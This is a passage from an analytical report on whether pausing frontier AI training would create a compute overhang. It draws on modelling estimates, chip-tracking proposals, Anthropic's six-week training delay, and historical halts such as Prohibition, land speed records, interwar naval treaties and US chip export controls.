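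The amount of compute matters just as much, and most pauses would not last ten years or have the construction boom in Plan A. If spending stayed flat for five years, the stock of compute would grow about 13-fold, and progress would be about 6 times as fast with Davidson's exponent or 3.6 times as fast with Gan's. Davidson's 25-fold speed-up would require construction to stay on trend for all five years.

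One reader of Forethought's essay objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time. If it takes a week to learn whether an attempt worked, more chips will not shorten that week. Another reader argued that current models acquire new skills too slowly for this kind of speed-up, because learning them requires retraining. If fixed waits took up 5% of the original year, a 625-fold speed-up of everything else would make the whole year only about 19 times as fast, and the 25-fold speed-up would make it about 11 times as fast. Fixed waits therefore narrow the gap between the estimates for 2033 and 2040, and between those using Davidson's exponent and Gan's.

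New methods could have the opposite effect. In Plan A, an international body decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a country leaving the deal could start using all the forbidden methods almost immediately. The calculation from compute alone leaves this out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a single efficient new algorithm would have a much larger effect in a world with this much hardware than in one that had restricted how much was built.

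### Freezing hardware instead of software

Davidson proposes starting with the opposite restriction. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories but let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Developers who used new methods as they arrived would leave much less unused capacity for anyone to exploit if the agreement failed.

The argument for starting with a hardware freeze is that it would be easier to reverse. Governments could later decide to build more, although new data centers and factories would take years. Undoing a hundredfold build-up would require destroying valuable facilities, and their owners would resist. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall and thinks this uncertainty favors the approach that keeps both options open.

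The AI Futures Project replies that compute is easier to track than methods. Inspectors can count chips and guard the buildings that hold them, but an algorithm can leak to a secret project undetected. Extra compute would also let developers choose less efficient designs that are easier to understand, an advantage Davidson accepts.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* describes how the scenario's tracking would work. The few companies that make AI chips would sell only to licensed customers, under inspection by both countries. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and inspectors could trace others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

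The missing 1.5% of the 53 million H100-equivalents estimated for the end of 2026 would be about 800,000, more than five times what a developer needs to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. Those chips would probably be scattered among many owners, so this is an upper limit on what one secret project could assemble. If the share of missing chips stayed the same in Plan A, a hundredfold build-up would also mean a hundred times as much untracked compute. To prevent that, the deal would have to track new chips much more completely than old ones, which should be possible because inspectors would follow new chips from the factory.

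Tracking also doesn't reduce the compute available if a government openly abandons the deal. For that case, Plan A relies on the two countries destroying each other's data centers, which would remove most of the build-up. Forethought doubts that governments would do this. They would have to detect a violation and act within days, and destroy chip factories too, or the violator could rebuild. By then, much of the economy might depend on those factories and data centers. If leaders hesitated, the whole stock of compute would remain in use.

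Some people who worked on Plan A also support hardware limits. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant suggested letting algorithms improve while heavily restricting the supply of compute, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Another ranked the idea among roughly five plans that could compete with the one in the scenario. The estimate assumes that scarce compute would greatly slow the search for better algorithms, which is plausible but untested on that scale.

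### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's recent postponement is a small real case of delaying a training run while research continues. In an essay passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to allow more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

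The AI Futures Project's modeling suggests a much smaller effect on capabilities. According to Lifland, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its other research and could keep improving its methods and existing models.

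If the company's compute grew fourfold and its software improved tenfold each year, a run that started six weeks late, in January, could also use about 1.5 times as much effective compute as the one it replaced.

Restrictions on research had larger effects in the same modeling. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays automation more than a six-week training delay does because it applies to each new model and slows the research that leads to the next one.

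These figures are medians of wide distributions produced by a model, so the case does not confirm that Anthropic lost only two or three days. The estimate also covers only the training delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety at the same time, which could slow it down more than the postponed run. A pause of several years could also set a developer back by more than 5% to 7% of the pause's length. A developer can spend six weeks improving models it has already trained, but over several years it would probably run short of improvements that don't require a larger model.

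## Historical cases of halted or restricted technologies

The projections so far assume that developers would make full use of the chips that piled up during a pause. We can check this assumption against past cases in which wars, treaties and laws halted other technologies while the engines, materials and methods behind them kept improving.

### What critics of a pause expect

Critics of a pause, including the AI researcher Nora Belrose in 2023, argue that AI would jump back toward its earlier trend once the pause ended. Belrose thought governments would find it much harder to stop hardware research than training, because the same chips have many other uses. The price-performance of AI chips doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would be 16 times as fast after a ten-year pause and 256 times as fast after twenty years. If the pause ended all at once, developers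 could immediately use all of that improvement for training. Belrose considered a sudden end likely, since countries outside the pause would be catching up and pressure to lift it would grow. Gan notes that in 2026 Bostrom listed a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

Belrose's figures give only a fourfold gain over five years because they count improvements in chip speed but not the growing number of chips. On the flat-spending path, the compute stock grows about 13-fold in that time. The inference from better inputs to a sudden jump in the technology itself is more doubtful.

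### Heninger's survey

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies whose graphs showed a clear upward trend, a flat stretch, and then rapid growth back to the old trend line. The halt also had to come from outside the technology, for example from a war or a law, and the later growth had to come from better inputs.

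Heninger went through several hundred graphs from two collections. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a product's average cost and output over time. AI Impacts' own study of sudden technological progress has 21 cases, most of which cover record performances. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized. Grace (2020), summarizing the AI Impacts study, called much of its data "at least somewhat unreliable" but expected the broad outlines to be right.

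Heninger excluded optical fiber and particle accelerators because nobody had imposed a halt on either. Optical fiber otherwise fit the pattern of a pause followed by catch-up. The capacity of the cables stopped growing, then caught up with its old trend and stayed on it for another decade. Growth stopped because the fourth generation of cable needed three major changes that had to work together, while most generations needed only one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as engineers reached the limits of one design and moved to the next.

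Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, did come from outside the industry. Industrial methods improved during those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so production costs could have dropped sharply on repeal. Heninger found no cost data to make the comparison. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which suggests that costs didn't fall much, but the evidence is weak because drinking habits may also have changed.

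Nuclear power was restricted but never halted. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. If the potential for cheaper reactors had kept growing at the old rate under those rules, repealing them would make reactors about a million times cheaper, but even advocates of nuclear power hope for only a tenfold reduction. Heninger concedes that the trend would probably not have lasted that long even without the stricter rules.

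Most of the other graphs had either no clear trend or pauses followed by growth at the same pace or slower. Heninger concluded that catch-up growth is at least uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one.

He gives several reasons. Temporary bans tend to be extended or replaced by lasting rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines followed when it ended. A ban also drives away investors quickly and researchers more slowly, but the researchers are harder to win back. Finally, the inputs may stop improving if a ban removes one of their main buyers. Only this last reason bears directly on how much hardware would build up, since the others concern whether anyone would be allowed or able to use it.

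### Land speed records

The land speed record is the only case in which Heninger found that growth was faster after a halt caused by outside events. John Cobb drove at about 369 mph in August 1939, just before the Second World War, and raised the record to 394 mph in 1947. Nobody improved on that until 1963, when Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a jet car. By November 1965 the record was 601 mph.

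The explanation fits the overhang argument because engines are the main input to land speed, and the war sped up the development of jet engines, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. A straight line through the records of 1922 and 1939 rises by about 14 mph a year and reaches roughly 725 mph by late 1965. On that measure, the jet cars recovered about two-thirds of the progress lost since 1939. The record then rose by only about 5 mph a year over the next three decades.

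However, the war accounts for only part of the 24-year gap, and the later jump in speed required a new design and a change of rules as well as better engines. In July 1964 Donald Campbell's Bluebird used a gas turbine to drive its wheels and reached 403 mph, only 9 mph faster than Cobb in 1947. Cars pushed by jet thrust passed 530 mph three months later. The sport's rules had required record cars to be driven through their wheels, and its two governing bodies did not agree to recognize jet cars on equal terms until that December.

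AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports that the record rose by 1.8 mph a year before a burst of faster progress and by 164 mph a year during it. It took the speeds from Wikipedia without checking them. The dates and speeds of famous record runs are probably accurate enough for this purpose, but the choice of trend line matters more. No record was more than ten years ahead of a single trend line through the whole history, but four were 12 to 25 years ahead when the history was divided into several shorter trends.

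Heninger also points out that little money was at stake. The most expensive record cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars. If the technology had been more valuable, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner, which would have made the growth smoother.

### Navies between the wars

A reader of the survey proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a better match. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets of large warships and agreed not to build new ones for ten years. The 1930 London conference extended the ban on building by five years, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019), and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

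The reader argued that aircraft had kept improving while countries built few ships, so the United States could expand its power at sea very quickly once it entered the war. Counting a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one, the reader calculated that American carrier strength grew more than eightfold in four years. The official counts of ships in service, from the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1917-*, give slightly less than sevenfold:

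| Date | Battleships | Fleet carriers | Escort carriers | Surface warships, excluding carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1923 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| July 1931 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 119 |
| July 1936 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 147 |
| June 1940 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 237 |
| December 1941 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 225 |
| August 1945 | 23 | 28 | 71 | 833 |

Most of the US Navy's growth came during the war rather than when the treaties ended. Its surface warships increased by about half in the five years to December 1941, then nearly fourfold in less than four years. The treaties had stopped countries from building battleships, but the navy had added only two by the time of Pearl Harbor. It ended the war with 23, compared with 39 at the end of the First World War, although the later ships were larger.

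Aircraft carriers grew fastest, but the treaties had never halted them. The treaties allowed the United States 135,000 tons of carriers, and according to the U.S. Navy's history of the agreement, this encouraged countries to convert unfinished battleships into carriers instead of scrapping them. A cap on large training runs could likewise push developers toward whatever it still allowed.

Heninger investigated the example and replied that total tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. He withdrew that claim after talking to Bean, who writes Naval Gazing. Bean told him that the figures mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Heninger concluded that no dataset for the period was accurate to within a factor of two. He added that a country's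 tonnage mostly reflects how threatened it feels, and so how much it spends, rather than the state of the technology.

The dataset was probably the one Crisher and Souva describe in *Power at Sea*, which covers the same years, 1865 to 2011. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) has since extended the series to 2025. Crisher and Souva say the original dataset counts only the tonnage of active warships, so either Bean's criticism is partly mistaken or the data do not follow that definition. The official American counts do not have this problem, and they are enough to date the surge to the war.

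### Who else buys the input

Land speed record cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the halt in record attempts did not affect engine makers. When navies stopped buying thick armor plate for battleships, however, the armor industry shrank because they had been nearly its only customers.

*Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* follows four Sheffield steel companies that had made about 70% of the armor for British warships. In October 1921 one of them, John Brown, received orders for 9,700 tons of armor, enough to keep its plant busy for two years. The government suspended the orders within weeks. Another shipbuilder, Beardmore, had £4.2 million of orders but completed £11,000 worth. The chairman of a third company, Cammell Laird, had already warned that its armor equipment was "useless for any other purpose". The companies dismissed skilled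 workers who had taken years to train.

After fifteen years of restriction, Britain had less capacity to build battleships than when it stopped, although the government had preserved some of it. In 1927 the minister for the navy told Parliament that small orders were preserving armor plants of great national importance at a reasonable price (Hansard, 1927). *After ‘The Arsenal of the World’* reports that by 1930 mergers had reduced Sheffield's five arms makers to three, which relied on subsidies and low orders and then struggled to meet demand when rearmament began in 1936. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval manufacturing, describes shortages of skills and plant by 1937, with armor plate and large guns among the worst bottlenecks.

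If a pause stopped only the largest training runs, AI chips would be closer to jet engines than to armor plate, because most of the chips already do other paid work. Heninger expected chip progress to slow because AI is a major market for graphics processors and the only market for Google's TPUs. That argument is stronger for a ban on all AI than for a cap on the size of training runs.

However, a technology does not always jump forward when a restriction ends, even if its inputs had other customers in the meantime. Grain and factory equipment had plenty of other buyers during Prohibition, but there is no sign that alcohol became much cheaper afterward.

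### Objections and the size of the sample

Several readers thought Heninger's examples supported the opposite conclusion. One wrote that they all looked like good examples of overhang. Another objected to the survey's one-word summary, "No", because land speed records came close. This reader suggested reporting that none of the cases matched and one barely did. Heninger answered that the examples only resemble overhang, and that he had left out the hundreds of graphs that look nothing like it.

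A third reader pointed to nuclear power, where engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that utilities have mostly not built. The reader expected that if the rules were relaxed, the industry would grow slowly while it rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, then faster, but would not fully return to its earlier growth path. The reader also argued that overhang is a normal part of development, because every technology cannot proceed until its last missing ingredient is available. Heninger replied that a series of technical breakthroughs can produce the same curve as a pause and recovery, but by a different mechanism.

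Deep learning was also suggested as a case, because researchers have often beaten earlier results quickly by trying methods that only newer chips could run. This is good evidence that better hardware helps, but nobody had halted the research beforehand.

The most damaging objection is that halts imposed from outside are rare. Of the several hundred graphs, only those with such a halt can test the claim, and Heninger names just a few. If five technologies had gone through such a halt and none had jumped afterward, the true chance of a jump could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The survey can therefore show that a jump does not always follow a halt, but it cannot give a probability for AI. The cases are more useful for learning what a jump depends on, such as whether the input has other buyers.

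Another difference is that the survey looks for a jump in performance, while this report projects the feasible run, which is a measure of inputs. Jet engines, for example, were available for several years before anyone set a record with one. Similarly, a large stock of chips could exist at the end of a pause even if AI systems improved only slowly afterward.

### Limits on China's access to chips

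U.S. restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China are a partial test of how restrictions affect AI. They began in October 2022 and have changed several times, while Chinese developers have remained free to train models of any size. Epoch AI found that from 2023 through 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The six-month gap in Gan's 2026 model is similar.

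That gap is small for a country with about a seventh of the American compute, and it is roughly what the chip shortage alone would produce. At the 50-fold yearly growth in effective compute assumed earlier for a world without a pause, a developer with a seventh of the chips but equally good methods would be about six months behind. If software improved threefold a year instead of tenfold, the lag would be nearly nine months. This suggests that Chinese developers have had methods nearly as good as their American rivals', although national totals are a crude guide to the largest run in each country, and smuggled chips and data centers abroad make the comparison less precise.

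Chinese developers did not have to find all of those methods themselves, because they could read published research, distill stronger American models, and see from each new American release what was possible. Their record is therefore mainly evidence about catching up with an existing frontier on modest hardware.

US export limits restricted Chinese developers' hardware but not their training, so they gained experience with large runs but could not build up a large reserve of unused chips. A training pause would do the opposite, leaving developers with plenty of chips and no recent experience of using them at full scale. A closer test would come if the United States lifted its limits and Chinese developers suddenly received several times as many chips. The time they took to start larger training runs would be direct evidence of how fast a developer can put new hardware to use, although they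 would still have American models to learn from.
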